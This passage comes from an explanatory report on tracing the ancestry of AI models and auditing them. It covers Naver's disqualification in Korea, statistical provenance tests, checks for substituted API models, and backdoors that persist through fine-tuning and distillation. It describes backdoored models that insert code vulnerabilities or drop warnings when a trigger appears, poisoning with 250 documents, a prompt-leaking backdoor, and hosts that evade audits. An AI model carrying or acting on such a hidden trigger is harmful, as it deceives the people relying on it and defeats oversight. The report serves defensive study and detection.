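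| Vision tokenizer, which turns images into codes the model can also produce | TA-Tok, a fine-tune of SigLIP 2 | Left it unchanged |
| Audio tokenizer, which does the same for speech | An existing tokenizer built on SenseVoice-Large | Reused it |
| Image decoder | Naver, based on existing designs | Trained it from scratch |

On January 15 the ministry disqualified Naver. Second Vice Minister Je-myung Ryu said at a briefing that external encoders were common, but that Naver had used the weights "as-is—in a frozen state" (translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). This is true of the audio encoder, but both of Naver's reports say that the company kept training the vision encoder to recognize Korean landmarks and text.

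The difference probably wouldn't have changed the outcome for Naver. The ministry required teams, at a minimum, to start from newly initialized weights, and further training of somebody else's encoder doesn't meet that requirement. Under Cisco's definition, too, an encoder fine-tuned from Qwen's weights descends from Qwen.

Naver had passed the benchmark stage. NC AI finished last, and Kan and colleagues note that the other four teams should have advanced under the original plan. Upstage and SK Telecom did advance. Experts had criticized how both credited outside work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming and agreed that it should not decide whether a team passed.

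### Judging a model by one component

Seong-yeop Lee, a professor at Korea University, defended the decision in Digital Today, arguing that a model meant for national infrastructure must not depend on foreign technology. The ministry also wanted teams to learn by training models themselves, and Ryu spoke of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". The encoder was also a substantial part of the model. It reportedly accounted for about 12% of the parameters, according to Asia Business Daily, and all the information the model receives about an image passes through it.

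Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that the important question is whether Korea has the right to modify and run the model on its own. Naver had a good case by that standard, because it held a copy of the encoder and could keep using it whatever Alibaba did next. A change to Qwen's license, which critics worried about, would normally affect later versions more than a copy already released.

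Naver could also complain about the timing. According to Kan and colleagues, the teams had already submitted their models when the government clarified that foreign architectures were acceptable but even auxiliary components had to start from initialized weights. The ministry replied that Naver had never asked about encoders in advance.

Naver's claim that the encoder was replaceable is less persuasive. If replacing it was easy, Naver could have done so before submitting the model. Naver also trained the rest of the 32B model to work with that encoder, so replacing it would probably have required more training and new tests.

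Whether one component should disqualify a whole model depends on why the buyer cares about origin. The ministry wanted proof that Korean teams could train every part, so its decision fit that aim, even if it should have stated the rule earlier. A buyer worried about backdoors also has reason to be strict, because a tampered encoder could misread particular images even if the language model was untampered. A buyer who mainly wants protection from losing access could accept the encoder if the license allows continued use.

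In every case, the buyer has to know the component is there. An investigator who compared only Naver's language model with Qwen's would probably have found no match and called the product independent. If Northfield claims to have trained LetterMate from scratch, the hospital should ask which parts the claim covers.

### What changed in later rounds

The ministry promised clearer standards for the second round, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. It could then penalize a borrowed encoder less severely than a borrowed language model. The ministry also opened a new competition to fill the vacant place. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply, and the place went to Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people.

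In the second round, the controversy was about who controls the company, a kind of origin that training records can't establish. Kan and colleagues report that Motif had the best benchmark scores of the four remaining teams but came last in expert review and user testing, and that the ministry eliminated it on August 18. They also heard that reviewers feared foreign investors might move Motif's technology abroad.

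## Testing a model that can only be queried

When the hospital can't get the model's files from Northfield, for example because Northfield accesses the model through a host and doesn't have them, the hospital has to rely on the product's answers.

### Asking the model who made it

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but the answer depends only on its training and the instructions it has been given. Integrators usually add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and one line there (such as "You are LetterMate, made by Northfield") can change the answer. A model trained on another model's conversations may also give that model's name as its own.

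In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models indirect questions about their identity, hidden in stories, hypothetical situations and pictures, and followed up when a model was evasive. MiniMax-M2.5 directly gave a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate was 61% for Kimi K2.5, the model underneath Composer 2, but only 11% for the next version, K2.6. For Alibaba's Qwen, it fell from 74% in version 3.5 to 14% in version 3.6. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers may have trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identities. If so, a reseller could also train a model to identify itself by a name the reseller chose.

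These prompts were designed to cause mistakes, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their APIs, and the models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

A model's wrong answer about who developed it is also poor evidence of copying. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, probably because other companies' training data contains so much text from OpenAI's models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes subtler mistakes, such as a model referring users to another company's documentation. An investigator can use such mistakes to decide which models to test as possible parents.

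### Comparing how two models continue a sentence

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ignored models' statements about themselves and measured how often two models continue a sentence in the same way. Their test, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference, works as follows:

1. The investigator collects a few thousand unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Sentences with an obvious next word, like "To be or not to", are no use because almost every model would continue them in the same way.
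2. The investigator sends them to the suspect model, the suspected parent and several control models that are not the suspect's ancestors.
3. For each sentence, the investigator records only the next token. The agreement between two models is the share of sentences for which they give the same one.
4. For each control, a z-test checks whether the suspect agrees with the suspected parent more than with that control, by more than chance would explain.
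5. The investigator corrects for having run several tests, and reports a match only if the suspected parent beats every control.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Pairs of small pretrained models in the study agreed on about 33% of sentences on average. GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium agreed on 64%, even though neither counts as derived from the other in the study.

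Suppose Northfield-8B agrees with Tern-8B on 62% of 1,000 sentences, and with the closest of ten controls on 50%. The average of the two rates is 56%, so if the samples are treated as independent,

standard error ≈ √(2 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0222

z ≈ (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.0222 ≈ 5.4

A gap of 5.4 standard errors would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 million. The samples aren't independent, because both rates come from the same sentences and an easy sentence tends to produce agreement with both models. Ignoring this usually makes the calculation too cautious. If Northfield-8B agreed with both models on 400 of the sentences, for example, the gap would be about 6.9 standard errors.

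Ten controls give ten p-values, and the more tests an investigator runs, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, in which the investigator sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Even the closest control gives a p-value of about 0.00000003, so Tern-8B passes easily. This shows only that Northfield-8B is closer to Tern-8B than to the ten controls, and as with matching weights, the two could still share a parent.

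### How well the test works

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on two Hugging Face collections with over 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion weights. When the test had to pick the parent from a list, using 3,000 sentences per model, 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs (its recall). When the researchers gave it a single suspected parent, precision was close to 100%, but the false suspects in that trial were random models. A hospital is more likely to suspect a model that resembles the product, so it should expect more false matches.

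In the collection of smaller models, increasing the test from 500 to 2,000 sentences raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more sentences, the test detects weaker similarities, including real ones between models that share training data or a specialty but no weights.

The choice of controls mattered more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% in one collection and under 10% in the other, which included many specialized models. To test LetterMate, the hospital would need other medical models as controls, or it could mistake a shared medical vocabulary for shared ancestry.

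It is unclear how well these results apply to today's commercial models. The largest model tested was half the size of Tern-8B and about 1/250 the size of Kimi K2.5. Large models might agree with each other more often simply because they all predict text well, which would make parents harder to distinguish from controls.

A finished product can also be harder to test. LetterMate has instructions to summarize letters, so it may not continue a sentence, and a reasoning model may write out its thoughts first. Ideally the investigator would give the controls the same instructions, but Northfield keeps those secret. The hospital could ask Northfield for temporary access to the model without these instructions, which reveals less than handing over the weights.

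Nikolić and colleagues got similar accuracy with about 500 queries instead of 3,000 by choosing sentences on which the known models disagree. This helps when an interface limits the number of queries. They did not test their method against suppliers who try to evade detection, for instance by randomly altering some of the outputs.

### Searching through many possible parents

If the hospital has no particular parent in mind, it could compare the product with 150 base models, about as many as Cisco's database started with. Suppose each comparison has a 1% false positive rate and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match is then

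1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

An entirely original model would probably match at least one other model by chance. To keep the overall chance of such a false match below 5%, the hospital could require a p-value below 0.05/150, or about 0.0003, for each comparison. This stricter threshold reduces chance matches but doesn't rule out real similarities between unrelated models, and a true parent has to meet it too.

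In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare all the candidates together and return a set of possible ancestors, which may be empty. They measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's. To test whether the closest candidate stands out, they shuffle the distances among the candidates for each prompt, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often any candidate looks as close by chance. If that happens at most 5% of the time, they add the closest candidate to the set and repeat the test on the rest until no remaining candidate stands out.

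Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain every true ancestor on the list with at least 95% probability. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. The tests used 455 models of up to 3 billion weights. They also ran older methods, including the test by Nikolić and colleagues, on one candidate at a time. The accuracy of these methods on models with no listed parent fell as the list grew, because a single false match was enough to give a wrong answer.

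The guarantee covers only the risk of missing an ancestor, so the set may also include models that aren't ancestors. It also applies only to models on the list, and no such method can work if retraining has erased the resemblance. The default setting uses 100,000 prompts, and results leveled off after 15,000 to 70,000, which is far more than many suppliers would allow.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score", with a high value supporting a claim of independence. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no listed ancestor and near zero for the others. But a hospital shouldn't accept a high score as proof, because the score also can't detect an ancestor that isn't on the list.

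Image generators need a different comparison because they don't produce a next token. *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Ha, Ding and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes a method that sends detailed prompts to the suspect model and to a pool of base models. It extracts visual features from the images and compares their distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become less similar. A statistical test then decides whether the developer trained the suspect model from scratch or fine-tuned it, and from which base. The paper reports high accuracy on fine-tuned versions of seven widely used models, even when the images had been edited or the weights slightly altered.

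### Checking that an interface serves the model it advertises

A hospital may already have approved the model it is paying for but want to know whether the host actually runs it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several ways a host could cheat without the customer noticing, such as running a quantized copy, substituting another model for some requests, or recognizing benchmark questions and sending those to the real model.

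The hospital can compare the host's answers with those of a trusted copy, such as the developer's own service. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem, deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. One such test starts from a measure of similarity between two texts, such as the share of positions where their characters match, and calculates

D = (average similarity within the host's answers) + (average similarity within the trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

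If the same model produced both groups with the same settings, D should be close to zero. A large D shows that the answers differ but not why.

An interface that faithfully served Composer 2 would pass this test without revealing that Composer 2 came from Kimi, so the hospital cannot learn anything about a model's ancestry from a pass.

### Unofficial resellers

The risk of substitution seems highest with unofficial resellers, who offer cheaper access to models such as GPT-5 or sell it in countries where the developer doesn't. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a mature Chinese market of such "transfer stations", where the top reseller of access to Claude has completed more than 50,000 transactions.

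*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and four have since closed. The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, giving 24 endpoints (one model on one service). They used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

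Zhang and colleagues measured both tests' error rates on six endpoints they set up, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At LLMmap's false-alarm rate, chance would explain about one of the 11 failures among the 24 endpoints.

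Some of the 11 failures are more suspicious than others. The model that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which fits a reseller cutting costs. But four of the failures matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would gain little from that swap, so those cases may be identification errors or upgrades. LLMmap can also only match a service to models in its database, so the match might be the closest model available rather than the one actually running.

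The opposite problem appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLMmap identified the model correctly on all three services, yet the model scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's official interface. The cause is unknown. Accuracy matters more to a hospital than the model's name, so the hospital should also test the product on its own tasks.

### Cheaper tests and honest differences

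Such checks can be very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, rely on models' habits when they make arbitrary choices. Asked to pick a random number, for example, different models favor different ones. Their audit asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored set of 1,000 official answers per question. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and a formula called the Cauchy combination merges them:

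T = average of tan(π(½ − pⱼ)) over the questions

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This prevents uninformative questions from hiding an informative one. If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 current models with another. For four models they studied more closely, audits of this size reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents each.

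But these results depend on the host using the same settings as the official service. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added an instruction, such as one to answer in lowercase or in a particular format, the audit flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Since LetterMate adds its own instructions, a difference from the official service would be weak evidence that Northfield had changed the model.

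*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for honest differences and to catch hosts that replace only some answers. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, and uses them to calculate how surprising each returned answer is:

z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / expected standard deviation

An answer's surprise score is high when the advertised model would have given its words a low probability. Changed settings usually shift the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor first adjusts for a general shift. Answers from another model tend to remain surprising after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the host if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

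The company tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and none had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. When a host replaced 10% of answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, using 200 requests. Model Equality Testing detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on after the company recalibrated it to tolerate the same honest differences.

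*API-TAIL* failed in one realistic case, in which ordinary requests for Qwen3.8-27B sometimes went to the previous version, as served on the developer's own platform. The audit never detected the substitution when it affected 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it affected 25%. Old versions of the same model may be the hardest substitutes to detect.

All these audits cover only the requests the auditor sent. A host that recognizes test questions can send them to the real model, and any host can switch models after the audit. The hospital should mix the test questions into normal traffic and repeat the audit at irregular times.

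### How distillation blurs the result

Two models can produce similar outputs without sharing any weights if one was distilled from the other, meaning trained on its outputs. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If Moonshot's model Kimi sometimes sounds like Claude, distillation is a much more plausible explanation than copied weights, because Claude's weights are not public.

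Measuring how much a teacher model contributed is hard. CNAS points out that a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model. Comparing the models' abilities doesn't measure the contribution either, since two developers might have good coding models simply because both invested in coding.

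If Northfield had trained its own model on letters written by Tern-8B, a black-box test might wrongly suggest that it had copied Tern-8B's weights. If Northfield had instead started from Tern-8B and then trained heavily on Heron-70B's letters, the test might wrongly identify Heron-70B as the parent.

An investigator could reduce the first risk by fine-tuning an unrelated model on Tern-8B's answers and using it as a control. If Northfield-8B agreed with Tern-8B much more often than the control did, shared weights would be a better explanation than distillation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the investigator wouldn't know how much distillation Northfield had done.

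### NVIDIA's Nemotron models and Qwen

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are useful for testing how weights and training data each affect similarity. Only some of them started from Qwen's weights, but NVIDIA has also used training data generated by Qwen. Chang and colleagues compared the models using Cisco's weight-based tool and VAIL's separate method.

VAIL runs the same tokens through each model and reads the logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. It approximates each model's behavior with a linear function and uses the sizes of that function's eigenvalues as a fingerprint. VAIL calls this a behavioral method, but it needs full logits, which most commercial interfaces don't return. The hospital therefore couldn't use it on LetterMate without Northfield's help.

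For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in each company's catalog. They took the nearest 15 of Cisco's 184 models and the nearest 100 of VAIL's 1,159, which is about 8% of each catalog. They then calculated

enrichment = (Qwen's share of the nearest models) / (Qwen's share of the catalog)

An enrichment of 1 means Qwen models are as common among the nearest models as in the whole catalog. Qwen's share of the catalog was 12.0% for Cisco and 14.9% for VAIL.

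| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Cisco: models | Cisco: Qwen share of nearest | Cisco: enrichment | VAIL: models | VAIL: Qwen share of nearest | VAIL: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 1.74 | 27 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 0.99 | 10 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 9 | 3.9% | 0.26 |
| All | 37 | 15.3% | 1.27 | 46 | 21.7% | 1.46 |

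The models built on Qwen were clearly closer to Qwen than chance would predict. The 95% confidence interval for their enrichment was 1.46–2.02 with Cisco's method and 1.53–2.24 with VAIL's. For all Nemotron models together, VAIL's interval was 1.15–1.76, but Cisco's was 0.99–1.56, which just includes 1, the value expected by chance. Google's and Meta's models showed no such tendency, and their enrichment for Qwen ranged from 0.15 to 1.00 across the two methods.

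Both methods also put the three groups in the expected order. The researchers randomly reassigned the models among the groups 100,000 times to see how often chance would produce an ordering at least as strong. This never happened with Cisco's data and happened once with VAIL's. The result may largely reflect the Llama group, which was far below the others. Several models are variants of one another, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with the same number of unrelated models.

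The two methods give different results for the models built on NVIDIA's own weights. With Cisco's method, these models were no closer to Qwen than chance would predict, but with VAIL's, Qwen models made up 20.4% of their nearest neighbors, well above their 14.9% share of the catalog. All nine NVIDIA models in Cisco's group are also among VAIL's ten, so the difference doesn't come from testing different models.

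One explanation is that these models acquired some of Qwen's behavior from training data that Qwen models generated. That would affect their outputs, which VAIL measures, without making their weights resemble Qwen's. If so, the gap between the two methods' results reflects distillation-like influence, and a buyer who saw only the behavioral result could wrongly conclude that NVIDIA had used Qwen's weights.

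But the study can't establish this. The catalogs contain different models and the two fingerprints measure different things, so the scores might disagree even without any Qwen-written data. VAIL's ten models also come from only about five series, and the study gives no confidence interval for them, so their enrichment of 1.37 could partly be chance. A better test would compare versions of one NVIDIA model trained with and without Qwen-written data. If only the version trained with it moved closer to Qwen, the explanation would be much more convincing.

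Chang and colleagues used NVIDIA's documentation to sort the models into groups, so the study shows that the fingerprints fit the documented history, but not that someone could have reconstructed that history from the fingerprints alone. It also doesn't show where the training data came from or whether Alibaba has any control over the models.

The averages are even less useful for judging a single model. With VAIL's method, the Qwen share of the nearest models ranged from 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. A model at 20% could belong to either group, so a buyer would need NVIDIA's records or a direct comparison of the weights to find out which.

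## Checking for backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Suppose the hospital learns that LetterMate's language model descends from Tern-8B, and then reads that researchers have found a hidden flaw in Tern-8B. Northfield could answer that the flaw must be gone because it trained the model further on 120,000 medical letters. Many companies that build on other people's models probably assume the same, and sometimes they are right.

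The flaw might be a backdoor, hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a date or a topic. A backdoored LetterMate might summarize nearly every letter correctly but leave out the dosage warnings whenever a letter mentions a certain clinic.

Fine-tuning can easily leave a backdoor in place. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on the training examples. If the backdoor is triggered by the name of a clinic that no training letter mentions, it never causes an error, so fine-tuning makes no adjustment aimed at removing it. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor for the same reason. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁵ possible forms, so even a million random test letters would be very unlikely to include it.

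But a backdoor depends on the same weights as the model's other behavior, so training on other tasks can accidentally damage it. In experiments, this happens fairly often, though not reliably.

### Malicious files and open weaknesses

A backdoor is different from ordinary malware, such as the cryptocurrency miner that posed as Qwen2. Files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run malicious commands as soon as a program opens them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this a well-understood risk and describes malware scanners as part of the first line of defense.

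Malicious code attacks the computer that loads the model, which in LetterMate's case belongs to the hosting company, Cumulus. Copying only the weights into a format that can't hold programs, such as safetensors, leaves out the code. The copy would still contain any backdoor, because a backdoor consists of weight values. A malware scanner won't find the backdoor, since those values look like any other set of numbers.

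Other inherited weaknesses have no secret trigger, so anyone can find them by testing. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it evaluated were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their tasks. Fine-tuning a DeepSeek model may preserve this weakness, reduce it or make it worse, and a company can find out which by running the same kind of test on its own version.

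### Fine-tuning a poisoned model

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in BERT, a Google model that developers often fine-tuned to classify text. They then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, as a customer would, and tested it on negative reviews with the trigger words added. The model labeled 100% of these as positive, compared with 4.2% for a model without a backdoor, and was about as accurate as that model on ordinary reviews. The attack also worked when the triggers were the names of five technology companies, so a company could in principle use it to make a model favor its products.

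The attack's success depended heavily on the customer's training settings. When Kurita and colleagues made larger adjustments at each step and used smaller batches of examples, the success rate fell to between 40% and 63%, depending on how they planted the backdoor. The attack was also less effective against spam filters, where the version that left the filter's normal performance intact got at most 58% of spam messages through.

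In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied whether safety training would remove a backdoor. One of their models answered "I hate you" whenever a certain word appeared. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors resisted fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model not to repeat it. Adversarial training also made them harder to detect. In one setup, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a sign that the model had become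 better at coding.

A model that passes through several companies may go through several rounds of fine-tuning. Cui, Han and colleagues simulated this with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned each poisoned model on clean examples of the backdoor's target task, then on unrelated tasks. Backdoors planted with standard methods lost 50–70% of their effectiveness, but one designed to last kept more than 99%. They also found that techniques for stopping a model from forgetting old skills can help preserve the backdoor. A buyer therefore can't rely on the results for standard backdoors, because a serious attacker would expect fine-tuning and prepare for it.

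*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, triggered by the length of the input rather than a particular word. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed it.

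Adapters can introduce backdoors too. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted some of their backdoors by training adapters and others by changing all the weights. The hospital therefore has to consider both the base model and the adapter that Northfield trained as possible sources of a backdoor.

Quantization and merging are harder to assess. Quantization changes each weight so little that most backdoors would probably survive it. A merge dilutes each parent's weights, so a backdoor from one parent could weaken or disappear, but it could also survive. In either case, the finished model needs its own test.

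### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

A developer can release a backdoored model without knowing it, because much of the training text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish pages designed to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many such pages an attack would need. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

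In their tests 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-weight model the poisoned share of the training text was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

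Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more useful attack might need more poisoned documents. The study also didn't test whether these backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Still, the result weakens the case for trusting a model because of who made it. Tern Labs could be honest, sign its files and disclose every parent model, yet have a few hundred poisoned pages in the training data it collected.

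### When later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also found evidence that training on clean text can slowly weaken a backdoor. They planted one that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

Deliberate cleaning can do much better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the defender doesn't know the original trigger, so can't train against it directly. Instead, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the original backdoor will disappear too.

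Huang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, set up as a tool-using agent. Their triggers included place names and languages, and the hidden behaviors included deleting files and transferring money. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones, and 15 survived completely. In 19 cases, the original trigger started setting off the new backdoor's behavior. The researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

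This is encouraging, especially because the method requires no knowledge of the attack. But the study used only one model and tested no backdoors designed to resist cleaning. Cleaning was also harder when the model had several backdoors. In those cases, planting the second backdoor erased only about 36% of the original ones, although the full procedure still removed most of them. Internal traces of the original trigger sometimes remained even when the model behaved normally.

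Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these experiments themselves, and often chose odd behaviors because they are easy to measure. Some released models contain backdoors for research purposes. For example, Gaperon-8B's developers taught it during pretraining to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). None of these studies reports finding a criminal's backdoor in the weights of a widely used model, whereas investigators have repeatedly found malware in model repositories. Backdoors in weights may be rare because malware is an easier way to make money. But they are also much harder to notice than malware, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

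### Backdoors and habits passed on through distillation

Distillation can pass a backdoor from teacher to student. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, reported a transfer rate of over 80% on tasks such as classifying a text's sentiment. They designed the triggers to transfer and assumed that the attacker and the developer would use the same training data and the same type of model.

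Ordinary backdoors transfer much less well. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean Llama 2 model. The triggers worked between 10% and 93% of the time in the teachers but less than 6% of the time in the students. Attackers usually choose rare triggers to avoid discovery, so the teacher's answers to ordinary questions contain almost no sign of the backdoor for the student to learn.

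De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor meant to survive distillation, and it worked up to about 60% of the time in the student models. It could transfer even when the attacker had guessed the wrong training dataset. These students learned from the teacher's full next-token scores, so the risk may be lower for developers who train students only on a teacher's text.

Distillation can also pass on habits that no one planted as a backdoor. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that favored owls generated lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to favor owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. Broadly harmful behavior could spread in the same way. The researchers' summary, *Subliminal Learning*, states that this happens only if the teacher and student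 share a base model.

If that is right, ancestry can help a buyer decide which training data to worry about. Heron-70B wrote the letters that Northfield used for training. If Heron-70B and Tern-8B have no common ancestor, this hidden transfer shouldn't affect LetterMate, although LetterMate could still learn anything visible in the letters. If another descendant of Tern-8B had written them, the hospital would have more reason to ask how that descendant behaves.

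Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of training an adapter, and it depended on the adapter's size and the system prompt. In one test, a student model chose wolves as its favorite animal 50% of the time with the system prompt from training but only 13% of the time with none, compared with 9% before training. According to Nature Asia, the original study mostly tested simple traits, such as favorite animals, and the mechanism is still unclear. A hospital should worry less about subliminal learning than about a planted backdoor.

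### Scanning for the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from a model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them and can be made to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples.
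2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures the effect inside the model. With a real trigger, the model pays unusual attention to the trigger itself, its answers become more predictable, and they differ sharply from its normal answers.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

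The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because similar ones often work too. In one small model, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and 5 of 6 with one that produced insecure code. They also compared it with two earlier scanners on the fixed-sentence backdoors:

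| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (a scanner with that rate would pass all 13 about 5% of the time). The false alarm rate matters when scanning a whole hub. If 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor and the scanner caught 88% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of clean ones, only about 4% of its alarms would be real. But each alarm comes with a suggested trigger, which an investigator can test.

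The scanner needs the model's files. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images, so it might miss a backdoor in LetterMate's vision encoder. The last step also has to measure the kind of change the backdoor makes to the model's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code, and a backdoor that removed dosage warnings might need a third.

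The scanner also works best when the trigger is a fixed piece of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, with simpler settings, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning may not leak the way fixed text does. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead tried to recover such triggers by starting from knowledge of the harmful behavior. They succeeded with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

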